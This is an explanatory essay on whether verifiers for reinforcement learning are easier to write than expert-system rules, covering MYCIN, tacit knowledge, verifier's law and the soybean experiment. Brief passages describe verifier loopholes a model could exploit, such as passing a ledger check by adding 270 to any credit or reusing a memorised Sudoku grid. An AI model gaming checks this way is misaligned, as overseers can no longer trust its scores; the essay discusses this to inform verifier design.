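# Whether task verifiers are easier to write than the rules of expert systems

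## What did expert systems need from experts, and what does a verifier need?

An expert system is a computer program that reproduces a specialist's decisions from hand-written rules and facts. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly for chemistry and medicine, and companies adopted them on a large scale in the 1980s. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts typical estimates of the investment at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. The boom ended within a few years. A common complaint in the literature of the period was that the rules had to come from experts, who found it very hard to supply them.

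Today's AI models acquire much of their skill through reinforcement learning instead. A model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier scores each one, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. A verifier, also called a "grader", is any automated means of scoring an attempt. Nobody has to write down how to do the task, only how to test the finished work, so this approach seems to avoid the trouble with expert systems. Critics answer that in much professional work, telling good from bad is most of the skill, and that experts can't put this judgment into words any more than they could their methods.

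### Inside an expert system

A group at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on blood infections and meningitis. It named the bacteria that were probably responsible and recommended drugs. In a blinded trial, outside specialists rated its advice about as highly as that of medical faculty. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints one of its rules, RULE036. In English, the rule is roughly this: if the organism is gram-negative (one of two broad classes of bacteria distinguished by a dye test), rod-shaped, and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides, a group of bacteria common in the gut. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

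An expert system's rules do nothing until its inference engine applies them. MYCIN's engine worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism from a patient's blood, it fetched every rule that concluded something about identity, including RULE036, and checked the conditions. If the program had no record of whether the organism was anaerobic, finding out became a new goal, and the engine looked for rules that could help establish it. If no rule could supply the fact, the program asked the physician, and if the physician couldn't answer, the engine dropped the rule that needed it and moved on. In van Melle's sample consultation, the physician answered some fifty questions, on subjects including stains, shapes, burns and fever, before the program printed a diagnosis and a dose of gentamicin.

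The engine carries uncertainty from one rule to the next by multiplying each rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its weakest condition. If the stain and shape were certain, but the organism was only 0.7 certain to be anaerobic, RULE036 would give Bacteroides a factor of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Other rules then use the result. RULE060, which Shortliffe reproduces in *Details of the Consultation System*, starts from the finding that the organism is Bacteroides and lists five drugs in order of preference, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at the top with 0.99 and carbenicillin at the bottom with 0.27.

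The engine contained no medical knowledge, so other projects could reuse it. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes how Feigenbaum's colleagues at Stanford replaced MYCIN's rules about infections with 55 rules about lungs. The resulting program, PUFF, interpreted breathing tests for a hospital in San Francisco. Feigenbaum concluded that the power of such programs comes mainly from the specialist's knowledge in them and only secondarily from their method of inference. The rules were therefore the laborious part, and MYCIN had nearly 500 of them by 1978.

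### Getting the rules out of the expert

A programmer called a knowledge engineer usually wrote the rules, working alongside the specialist. Srikanth (1989), in *Structuring Knowledge Acquisition Through Generic Tasks*, lists the main techniques. Engineers watched experts at work and interviewed them. They also used protocol analysis, in which the expert thinks aloud while solving a problem, and repertory grids, in which the expert rates cases on scales between two opposites. A typical project consisted mainly of a long series of interviews. After the expert-system boom had ended, Patel and Shortliffe (2014), in *Human-Intensive Techniques*, still described shadowing experts and asking them to explain their thinking.

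*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in which MYCIN's builders look back on the project, describes their routine. The expert told the engineer which rule to add or change. The engineer made the change and reran old cases to check whether anything had broken. If something had, the two discussed it and started again. If not, the expert tried the program on new cases, and they started again when it made a mistake. They stopped when a substantial number of new cases revealed no problems.

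The chapter also shows a user adding a rule: if the organism is an anaerobic gram-negative rod that came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, it is probably Bacteroides. Asked for a certainty on a scale of 1 to 10, the user types 9. The two conditions that RULE036 lacks raise the certainty from 0.6 to 0.9, and both numbers rest on someone's feel for such cases. Experts found these numbers awkward to assign. Some wanted to see the existing rules on the same subject first, so that they could rank the new evidence against them. MYCIN's builders had assumed that an expert could always write a rule without looking at the others, and they had to qualify that assumption.

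Feigenbaum called the acquisition of this knowledge "the bottleneck problem in the building of applications-oriented intelligent agents". The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, as it became known, is the slow, incomplete work of getting knowledge out of experts and into rules. People in the field came to see it as the main limit on expert systems. Feigenbaum thought much of what experts know stays private because they are unable to share it, not because they are secretive; the expert, he wrote, "knows more than he is aware of knowing". As evidence, he pointed out that doctoral students and medical interns have to serve something much like an apprenticeship.

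The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the same observation in the 1960s, when he remarked that we know more than we can tell. For example, we can pick out one familiar face among thousands but cannot say how. He called this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words.

Researchers disagree about how much of an expert's knowledge cannot be put into words. Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody can represent, but allows that experts can verbalise some of what they are unaware of knowing when they are asked about it directly or are in the middle of the work. Feigenbaum was more hopeful, and thought private knowledge would come out if a second person patiently analysed the expert's performance on a large number of specific problems. His evidence was the diagnostic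 program PUFF, whose engineers drew its 55 rules from 100 carefully chosen cases in under 50 hours with the expert. The expert was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated during this work, because the rules had gaps, contradicted one another, or led logically to the wrong diagnosis. Yet on 150 fresh cases the finished program agreed with the expert roughly 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement. PUFF was a real success, but its task was narrow and its inputs were mostly instrument readings.

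Writers of the period gave several reasons why most projects went less smoothly. After long practice, experts can no longer introspect on some of what they know, and Srikanth notes that some of what they can still access is spatial and hard to put into words. Vlaanderen points out that experts also get little practice at explaining themselves, because they mostly talk to colleagues who share their background. What experts report can also differ from what they do. Srikanth writes that they may be unaware of where their expertise lies, and that ordinary cognitive biases can skew their accounts. PUFF's wrong diagnoses are what one would expect from this gap, since the rules did not reproduce the decisions of the expert who had helped to produce them.

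The engineer was part of the difficulty too. In *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems*, Nwana, Paton and colleagues (1991) put first on their list of problems that the expert and the engineer hold different mental models of the task. The two cannot simply merge their models and can only keep revising them in conversation, in a language that suits neither the expert's skill nor the program. Srikanth suspected that the most important cause was an engineer who did not know what to look for. Nwana and colleagues also cite a British survey in which developers said they had no great problem getting experts to talk but found it hard to interpret and organize what the experts said.

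Shaw and Gaines (1996), in *Requirements Acquisition*, question the underlying assumption that experts already have finished knowledge for an engineer to collect. They argue that the expert and the engineer build a model together, and that much of what ends up in the rules did not exist before they started. If they are right, people who write verifiers may also have to work out their standard for good work as they write it.

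Accounts differ on how much the bottleneck contributed to the end of the boom. Tom Gruber, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the problem in the 1980s, calls it the main reason that expert systems never became widespread (*Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on his website). Senator gives several reasons: expert systems were unreliable at the edges of their subject, lacked common sense, could not learn, and cost a lot to maintain. But Senator also reports that firms selling inference engines without rules could not make a business of it, because most of the cost lay in acquiring and representing the knowledge.

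### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning starts with a set of tasks and a model that has already learned a great deal from text. Each task has an environment, which is the simulated setting, tools and data the model works with. The model attempts the same task several times, say eight, and the attempts differ because it generates its words partly at random.

Next the verifier scores each attempt. The simplest kind is an executable check, a program such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer. For work that calls for judgment, the verifier may be a second language model that uses a rubric, a written list of criteria. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model being trained, so that the steps in the better attempts become more likely and the steps in the worse ones less likely. The model then moves on to another task, and the cycle repeats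 many times.

"Better" here means better than the other attempts. In one widely used scheme the algorithm subtracts the average score of the group from each attempt's own score:

*advantage of attempt i = score of attempt i − average score of the group*

If three of eight attempts pass and score 1, and the other five fail and score 0, the average score is 0.375. Each pass then gets an advantage of +0.625 and each failure gets −0.375, so the model shifts towards what it did in the three that passed. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

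If the model passes with probability *p* on each try, a group of eight tries contains both passes and failures with probability 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. This is over 99% for a task that the model gets right half the time, but only about 8% for one that it gets right once in a hundred tries, so most of the effort on the harder task is wasted. The model can therefore learn nothing from a perfectly accurate verifier if every attempt scores zero. Partial marks help because they distinguish between attempts that would get the same score under pass or fail, but whoever writes the verifier then has to decide what counts as half-right.

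A verifier can leave out the reasoning that an expert-system rule had to include. Nobody has to know which step made a good attempt good. Training reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including any pointless detour, and the steps that matter stand out only over many attempts.

### The same task, written twice

In double-entry bookkeeping, bookkeepers record every transaction twice, once as a debit and once as a credit, so total debits should equal total credits. If a small company's debits for March total 48,210 and its credits total 47,940, there is an error somewhere in its books.

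A knowledge engineer building an expert system for this would sit down with a bookkeeper. The bookkeeper would look at the gap of 270 and offer some tricks of the trade, which might go into the program like this:

- IF the difference divides evenly by nine, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that someone swapped two digits in an entry.
- IF some entry equals the whole difference, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that someone recorded only one side of it.
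- IF some entry equals half the difference, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that someone put it in the wrong column.

The first rule works because swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. For example, 630 and 360 differ by 270. But about one gap in nine is divisible by nine by chance, so the rule needs a certainty factor. The certainty factors above are invented. In a real system, a bookkeeper would have to supply them.

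Those are the easy rules, the kind a manual might contain. The columns stay equal even when somebody enters an invoice twice or files a laptop under rent. An experienced bookkeeper catches these errors by noticing that a bill came too soon after the last one, or that the rent looks high for that building. The engineer can write a rule for each clue the bookkeeper describes, but next month's books will contain something that none of the rules covers.

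To write the verifier, someone takes a correct set of books, changes a credit of 630 on line 112 to 360, and stores the line number and the true amount. The model receives the altered books and has to return a line number and a corrected amount. The check passes the attempt if both match the stored pair. This takes a few lines of code, which contain nothing about nines, halves or the going rate for office space. Much the same code works for the doubled invoice and the misfiled laptop, with a different stored answer for each. A model that finds the error by a method no bookkeeper knows gets the same mark as one that finds it with the rule of nines.

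The author still has to decide which corrections the verifier should accept. It would be simpler to store nothing and pass any correction that makes the columns agree, but then a model could pass by adding 270 to any credit. That is a false accept, where a verifier passes bad work. Comparing the correction with line 112 prevents this but can cause a false reject, where a verifier fails good work. For example, a model would fail if it left the line alone and added a correcting entry of 270 at the end, as an accountant might well do. The check also covers only the kinds of error that its author thought to plant. To plant realistic ones, the author needs to know how books go wrong in practice, so some of the bookkeeper's knowledge is still needed, though as examples rather than as rules.

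It is much harder to write a verifier that checks whether the same company has set aside enough money for customers who will never pay. There is no equivalent of line 112 to compare the answer with. Two competent accountants could reasonably disagree, and the facts may not be known for a year. Unless the verifier's author waits for those facts, somebody has to write down what a sound estimate takes into account and how much weight each consideration should get. This is very close to what knowledge engineers were asking of experts in 1977.

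Writing rules and writing verifiers both require putting knowledge into explicit words or code. Rules specify how to do a task, while a verifier specifies what counts as doing it well. Computer science has a formal argument that checking an answer can be easier than finding one, but it concerns problems whose answers are exactly right or wrong, and much expert work is not like that. The argument therefore leaves open whether rules or verifiers are harder to write, and for which kinds of work.

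## Why should checking work be easier than explaining how to do it?

People can often tell that a result is right without any idea of how to produce it. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell that the mechanic has fixed the car, because it starts. The case for verifiers builds on this observation, and it has three premises:

1. People can recognise a good result without knowing how anyone produced it.
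2. Somebody can turn this recognition into an automatic score.
3. Given the score, training finds a procedure that nobody had to state.

Where all three are true, the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck does not arise. They are true of the altered ledger in the bookkeeping example and of much of mathematics. In July 2026, someone using the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about which polynomial maps can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the construction looked like a "massive miracle", but *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) notes that a brief calculation confirms it.

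The argument is much older than language models. Polanyi held that anyone who sees a problem must already have an unspoken sense of what will solve it, or they would not recognize the answer when they found it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, replied in 1976 that this required no tacit knowledge. He argued that a problem is well posed once there is a test for proposed solutions and a way to generate candidates. Chuma and colleagues, who recount the exchange, think later systems support Simon's view of the test. In AlphaProof, for example, a neural network proposes proofs and a proof-checking program accepts or rejects them. But Simon also expected that people could write down the hints that guide the search, whereas AlphaProof's search is guided by learned weights that contain no stated reasons. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the test has moved the tacit knowledge rather than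 removed it. That matters to anyone who wants to understand the proofs, but it doesn't weaken the argument for verifiers, because nobody has to put the knowledge that guides the search into words.

### From chess rules to verifier's law

The contrast with expert systems goes back at least to *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton. He argued that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only so far as it can verify that knowledge itself. His main example was chess, where many early programmers told the machine what kind of move to make in each kind of position. There were too many kinds of position, and as the programmers added rules, the rules increasingly interfered with one another in unexpected ways. These programs needed constant upkeep and soon lost to programs that searched ahead and scored the positions they reached. Sutton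 thought that expert systems and Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered common-sense facts, had the same weakness. People had to find the errors, so the systems could never outgrow what people could keep track of.

Search still relied on some hand-written knowledge. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not search to the end of the game, so it used a scoring function to judge the positions where its search stopped. People had coded what makes a position good into that function and tuned it by hand.

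Sutton wanted a system that checks itself, which goes further than having people write the checks. In a note dated a day earlier, Sutton (2001) warned that adding a way to verify knowledge is far harder than adding the knowledge unverified. It is easy to write "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor", but to verify it, a robot needs routines for finding the stairs, opening doors, coping with a closed stairway and recognising the lunchroom.

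Most of the labour in the lunchroom example goes into enabling the robot to try, so the example need not contradict the favourable argument. Once the robot can try, Sutton wrote, the further step to a verifier is less daunting. A robot that can attempt to sit down needs only a measure of its success at sitting to learn which things are chairs, without anyone defining a chair. In today's training, the environment serves the same purpose as Sutton's routines, and someone has to provide it as well as the verifier.

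Andrej Karpathy (2025) argues in *Verifiability* that in the 1980s, the best sign that computers would take over a job was that someone could specify it as a fixed procedure. The best sign now, he says, is that the work can be verified, because training can then produce programs that "we could never hope to write by hand". Karpathy counts bookkeeping among the jobs that were easy to specify. That is fair for adding up columns, but not for noticing that a laptop has been filed under rent. Expert systems tried to capture this less mechanical kind of work in rules.

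Karpathy calls a task verifiable if a model can start it afresh and make many attempts efficiently, and some automated process can reward each attempt. The last requirement builds premise 2 into the meaning of "verifiable". A task qualifies only if an automatic score is available, so the contrast doesn't show how hard that score is to write. If the verifier is an executable check, somebody still has to specify it by hand, as programmers did in the 1980s.

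Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned the same idea into a prediction. His verifier's law is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls the two "proportional", but only loosely, since he gives no units for either. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. As evidence, he points out that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also observes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so this record is weak evidence about work that nobody has made into a benchmark.

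### Three tasks under Wei's conditions

Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions. His examples range from a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check, to a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test. Legal memos fall somewhere between the two. Wei's closest example to a memo is an essay, which can take longer to fact-check than to write. Suppose the memo advises a company on whether it can enforce a clause that bars former staff from joining a competitor.

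| Wei's condition | Sudoku | Legal memo | New diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Yes on whether a cited case exists; often not on whether the advice is sound | Yes, once people settle which outcome matters |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Yes for citations; a lawyer may need an hour for the argument | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only if a program or a model does the checking | Only with a separate group of volunteers for each diet |
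| The score tracks quality closely | Yes | Two lawyers may mark the same memo differently | Loosely, since people vary and stray from their diets |
| It is easy to rank solutions | Not under pass or fail, though counting broken rules gives a rough order | Lawyers can rank memos, but not always in the same order | Yes, with enough volunteers |

The Sudoku verifier has to check that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, and that the grid keeps the puzzle's clues. If its author forgot the clues, the verifier would accept the same memorised grid for every puzzle. Still, anyone who knows the game can state all the rules in a sentence or two.

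Under verifier's law, the diet and the memo are both hard to verify, but for different reasons. Anyone can write down what would show that a diet works, such as fewer heart attacks over ten years than in a comparison group, but the test is slow and expensive. A senior lawyer can read the memo in perhaps an hour, but it is hard to say what the lawyer is looking for. Only the memo raises the problem that knowledge engineers had.

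### Preparing the check

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by researching it in advance. Checking a competition maths answer is trivial with an answer key, and nobody has to read a program to find out whether it works if they have a good set of test cases. Sometimes preparation only partly helps. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous ones is enough to check the common answers, but someone still has to look up the rest.

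Working out the answer in advance saves time because the model makes so many attempts during training. Suppose a mathematician needs ten minutes to read one attempt at a problem, and the model makes 800. Reading them all would take 133 hours. If the mathematician instead spends two hours solving the problem once, a program can compare all 800 answers with the solution in under a second.

Someone has to spend the two hours unless the author can start from the answer and build the task around it, as with the planted error on line 112. Similarly, an author who knows no method of factoring can multiply two large prime numbers and ask the model for the factors. Nobody can construct a sound legal judgment this way, so an expert has to do the preparation for the memo.

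Even then, an answer key has an advantage over an expert system's rules, because the expert has to do the work but doesn't have to explain it. If a radiologist marks a thousand scans as showing a tumour or not, a program can score a model's answers against those marks without knowing the radiologist's reasons. But this works only when right answers are short and look much the same. Two good memos on the non-compete clause may hardly share a sentence, so a program that compared attempts with a lawyer's own memo would reject most of the good ones. To prevent this, the verifier's author has to explain which features of the lawyer's memo matter. Test suites also require their authors to think of what could go wrong, and the suites in common use have gaps.

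### Recognising, stating and applying

Wei writes that in reinforcement learning, the ability to verify solutions is equivalent to the ability to create an environment. This overlooks the differences between three abilities. An expert who can recognise good work may not be able to state criteria that separate it from bad work, and a program may not be able to apply those criteria to work the expert has never seen.

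Wei says that engineers need years to build a website like Instagram, but that any layperson can quickly check that it is working properly. The layperson can check by using the site, but for a program to check it, someone has to list what "working properly" includes, for example that a new photo reaches followers and that a blocked user cannot see it. The layperson would also miss a security hole, so even the layperson's check is incomplete in this case.

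Polanyi's best example of recognition without description comes from police work. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that any description of a person will usually fit millions of others, though we could tell the person from all of them at a glance. British police therefore used a file of slides showing 550 facial characteristics, including different eyes, lips and chins, instead of relying on witnesses' descriptions. The witness picked the slides closest to the remembered face, and the police combined them into a composite picture. Polanyi later made the same point with the Identikit, a kit of drawn features. In both systems the witness has to match each feature against a remembered face and cannot say how they do it.

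The file was a partial success. It let witnesses express part of what they knew, but a composite served only as one clue among others. Even a photograph could be inadequate. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when shown photographs of a man suspected of being his accomplice, and recognised him only in a film of him walking about.

Like the slide file, a rubric breaks a whole into items, which are then scored separately. Frowd, Bruce and Hancock (2008), in *Changing the face of criminal identification*, explain that this works badly for faces because people see a face as a whole, and a feature looks different when the features around it change. People are therefore poor at describing or selecting single features. If lawyers read a memo in a similar way, it could satisfy every item on a rubric and still be bad.

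More recent police systems ask the witness to choose whole faces for their overall likeness. The software blends the chosen faces into new ones, and the witness chooses again. These systems have led to more correct identifications. They also support part of the favourable argument, because the witness guides the search by recognition alone, without stating a criterion. However, the witness has to look at every round of faces. Reinforcement learning needs scores for thousands of attempts with no expert present, so someone must write down the expert's standard or a model must learn it from the expert's choices. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) measures how much of people's judgment each approach captures.

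Polanyi may have exaggerated how little people can say about how they recognise things. He claimed that he could pick out his own raincoat among twenty others with no idea how he did it. *Tacit knowledge and practical and recognitional clinical skills* (2011), a draft chapter for a clinical book, questions this. It argues that he could surely point at the lapel and say that its shape was distinctive, even if he could not describe the lapel with the coat out of sight. On this account, people can put such knowledge into words, but only when the thing they are judging is in front of them.

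This fits the experience of knowledge engineers, who learned more from experts by going through cases than by asking for general rules. It also suggests that people writing verifiers should collect criteria from real attempts at one task at a time. A senior lawyer can mark the paragraph where a given memo goes wrong, but a verifier has to work on memos that do not exist yet, and some of those will go wrong in new ways.

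Even a well-stated criterion may be hard to apply. Textbooks list the symptoms of diseases, but Polanyi thought this knowledge useless to a medical student who had not learned to apply it at the bedside. The criterion "The memo answers the strongest counterargument" likewise helps only a reader who can tell which counterargument is strongest. A program in the 1980s could not have used such a criterion. An expert still has to think of the criteria, but they no longer have to be as complete as an expert system's rules did, because a model judge can now make a reasonable attempt at applying them.

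Polanyi thought the problem of tacit knowledge applies to checking too. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he wrote that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea, and that there are no firm rules for verifying or refuting a proposed solution either. Simon's reply works for a mathematical conjecture, because mathematicians can state exactly what would settle it. It works less well for a scientific theory that fits most of the data, because scientists have to judge whether the misfits matter. Their disagreement is about how much expert work is like the conjecture rather than the theory.

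### Is checking easier in general?

Many people who think checking is easier than doing have in mind the distinction between P and NP in computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a program can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

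John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this result supports much less than people think. Problems are in NP only if their solutions are easy to check, so the result means that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy. Wentworth calls this a rather less impressive claim.

He gives a counterexample from outside NP. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no program can determine for every program whether it halts. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the checker predicts it will halt and halting if the checker predicts it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so it cannot exist.

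Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the intuition comes from ordinary life more than from NP. It is easier to review papers than to write them, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, but judging one of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments and a definition of "tall". The customer can ask for a taller pile instead, just as a customer who cannot tell whether a program halts can send it back. Another commenter suggested asking for a proof along with the program and rejecting any proof that is too hard to follow.

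People who write verifiers can require work in a form that is easy to check, as AlphaProof's designers did by having it write proofs in a formal language. They can also fail any work that the verifier cannot determine to be right or wrong. This will reject some correct work, but training can tolerate some false rejections if enough good attempts still pass.

Wentworth answered that the main difficulty arises when someone is trying to get bad work past the check, because the check then has to hold up against any input. He argued that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. Christiano agreed about arbitrary software, but pointed out that a claim to have found a security hole is easy to check, since the finder can demonstrate an attack. He therefore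 expected AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems. A third participant objected that fixing one reported fault after another never establishes that none remain. Wentworth's worry applies to reinforcement learning even if nobody means any harm, because training favours whatever scores well, including bad work that the verifier passes.

Wentworth and Christiano never resolved their disagreement about verification. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth wrote that if he adopted Christiano's view of verification, most of his other views about AI would resemble Christiano's too.

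The exchange is less decisive for the comparison with expert systems than either side's examples suggest. Christiano's reviewers and fraud investigators are people using their own judgment, so they support the premise that recognition is often easy but leave open whether anyone could automate it. Wentworth's counterexample doesn't involve tacit knowledge, since "the program halts" is a clear criterion that no program can apply in every case. In most professional work, the difficulty is instead in supplying the criteria, which a model judge could then apply.

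### Are expert systems coming back?

Some critics already see a return to the expert systems of the 1980s. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that much of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better training data. AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions, model answers and reasoning aimed at particular skills. They also commission environments, often pixel-perfect copies of sites such as Airbnb and Amazon. Millidge estimated that the suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had yearly revenue of around $1 billion, and thought most of it came from this sort of work for the big laboratories. He calls it "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era", in which experts supply worked examples instead of rules. He says he has no detailed evidence and is relying on his experience in the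 field.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes this passage in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* and develops the complaint. He writes that a supply chain of companies now builds environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People do not need to rehearse every piece of software they might use, and Patel takes the need for this training as a sign that the models lack a human's ability to learn on the job.

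Patel describes a dinner where a biologist talked about examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook deep learning problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel did not dispute that, but he objected that it would not be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, and so on through the hundred things a day that call for judgment.

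This complaint is about the amount of labour, which is a separate problem from articulation. The biologist probably could not give a general description of what distinguishes a macrophage from its lookalikes. That would have been a serious problem for a knowledge engineer, but not for the AI researcher, because the biologist could label examples instead. Similarly, Millidge's experts mostly show how they would do a task, although they do have to write out some of their reasoning. Expert systems had both problems. Feigenbaum's bottleneck was mainly a matter of articulation, while much of the cost of maintenance came from the number of cases to cover.

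The remedies also differ. Cheaper labour would weaken Millidge's and Patel's complaint, as would models that transfer skills between tasks. One reader commented under Patel's essay that AI systems might eventually identify the skills they lack and build the environments to learn them. That could make it affordable to train for each laboratory's slides. But the systems would still need a standard for sound advice to produce a verifier for the legal memo, and the lawyers who have one may be able to apply it only to the memo in front of them.

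## Could experts of the expert-system era judge cases better than they could state rules?

If experts recognise the right decision more reliably than they can explain it, a program that learns from their decisions should beat one built from their explanations. Several researchers tested this while companies were building expert systems. The best-known test was on soybean diseases.

### The soybean experiment

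Ryszard Michalski's group at the University of Illinois built PLANT/ds, an expert system that diagnosed soybean diseases from things a grower could report without a microscope, such as leaf spots, the state of the stem, the month and recent rainfall. It had two alternative sets of rules. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues explain how they made each set.

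The researchers wrote the first set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they reach a diagnosis. Plain IF–THEN conditions were not enough. Some symptoms are crucial to a diagnosis and others only confirm it, so the researchers gave each rule a crucial part and a confirming part, and assumed that the crucial part should carry 80% of the weight. Some symptoms also matter only at certain times, as with mouldy seeds, which count towards a diagnosis of downy mildew only in September or October.

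In one of their examples, it is August, rainfall and temperature are normal, and the upper surface of the leaves has mildew. All three crucial conditions for powdery mildew and one of the two confirming conditions hold, so its score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew scores 0.79. The program ranks powdery mildew first and lists downy mildew as an alternative because their scores are within 0.2 of each other.

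A program produced the second set of rules without a description from anyone. It searched a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed for combinations of conditions that separated each disease from the rest. The 1980 paper by Michalski and Chilausky, usually cited for the experiment, covers 15 diseases, with 290 cases for learning and 340 for testing. On the 340 test cases, the two sets performed as follows.

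| | Rules from experts | Rules learned from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease was the first choice | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease was the first choice or an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of alternatives per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

Later writers usually quote only the first row, as 98% against 72%. The second row is much more favorable to the experts, whose rules nearly always put the right disease on a short list but often failed to put it first. MYCIN's experts had a similar difficulty with certainty factors, because they knew which evidence counted but not exactly how much. In the soybean system the researchers chose the 80% themselves, so they, rather than the pathologists, may be responsible for some of the shortfall.

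The British AI researcher Donald Michie often cited an earlier run of the experiment, from 1976. According to Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, the program learned from 307 cases of 19 diseases and misdiagnosed one of 376 new plants. The rules of Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in soybean diseases, scored 83%. Jacobsen worked hard to improve them and reached 93%, then gave them up and adopted the program's rules for reference.

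The exact figures deserve some caution. Marion Edwards could not reproduce the published results from a public copy of the data, according to notes that Bloedorn (1992) passed on to its keepers in *Soybean data explanation*. The copy differed from the original and contained errors. It listed 144 plants as having a normal stem and yet having "lodged", or fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. Two of the experts' rules also conflicted with the data. One expected rhizoctonia root rot when rainfall was below normal, but rainfall was above normal in all ten cases in the public copy and in ten of the seventeen in a second version from Michalski's group. If someone wrote the sign the wrong way round, the experiment counted a clerical error as a failure of expertise. But two faulty rules out of fifteen probably wouldn't account for the whole gap.

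The experiment used the pathologists' diagnoses as the correct answers, so the scores do not measure how accurate those diagnoses were. The scores do suggest that the diagnoses contained information that the stated rules left out.

### Growing a tree from examples

Michie thought that learning from cases could avoid the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck altogether. He pointed out that a master craftsman trains an apprentice mostly by presenting well-chosen examples, not by reciting rules. A program could learn from examples in the same way. This approach is called rule induction, and its most influential program was ID3, which the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan developed after attending Michie's course at Stanford in 1978.

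ID3 produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a decision. Suppose that a bookkeeper looks through eight bills and marks each one "pay" or "query":

| Bill | Second bill this month? | New supplier? | Over £1,000? | Bookkeeper's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Query |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Query |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Query |
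| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Query |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | Pay |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Pay |
| 7 | No | No | No | Pay |
| 8 | No | No | Yes | Pay |

ID3 starts with the question that does most to separate the two decisions. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy, which for a group with a fraction *p* of queries is

*H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

Entropy is 1 for an even mixture and 0 when all the decisions are the same. The eight bills are half and half, so they start at 1. Asking whether this is the supplier's second bill of the month gives one group of three queries, with entropy 0, and another of one query and four payments, with entropy 0.72. The average, weighted by the size of the groups, is 0.45. Asking about new suppliers only brings it down to 0.95, and asking about the amount leaves it at 1. ID3 therefore asks about the second bill first, and then repeats the calculation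 on the five bills it has not yet settled. The finished tree is:

- Is it the supplier's second bill this month? If so, query it.
- If not, is the supplier new? If not, pay it.
- If the supplier is new, is the bill over £1,000? If so, query it, and otherwise pay it.

The bookkeeper never had to state a policy on large bills from new suppliers, and may not have been aware of having one. But somebody had to think of the three questions at the top of the table. Michie acknowledged that he knew of no source for these attributes other than the expert. He thought experts had no trouble naming them, although they often included some that turned out not to matter.

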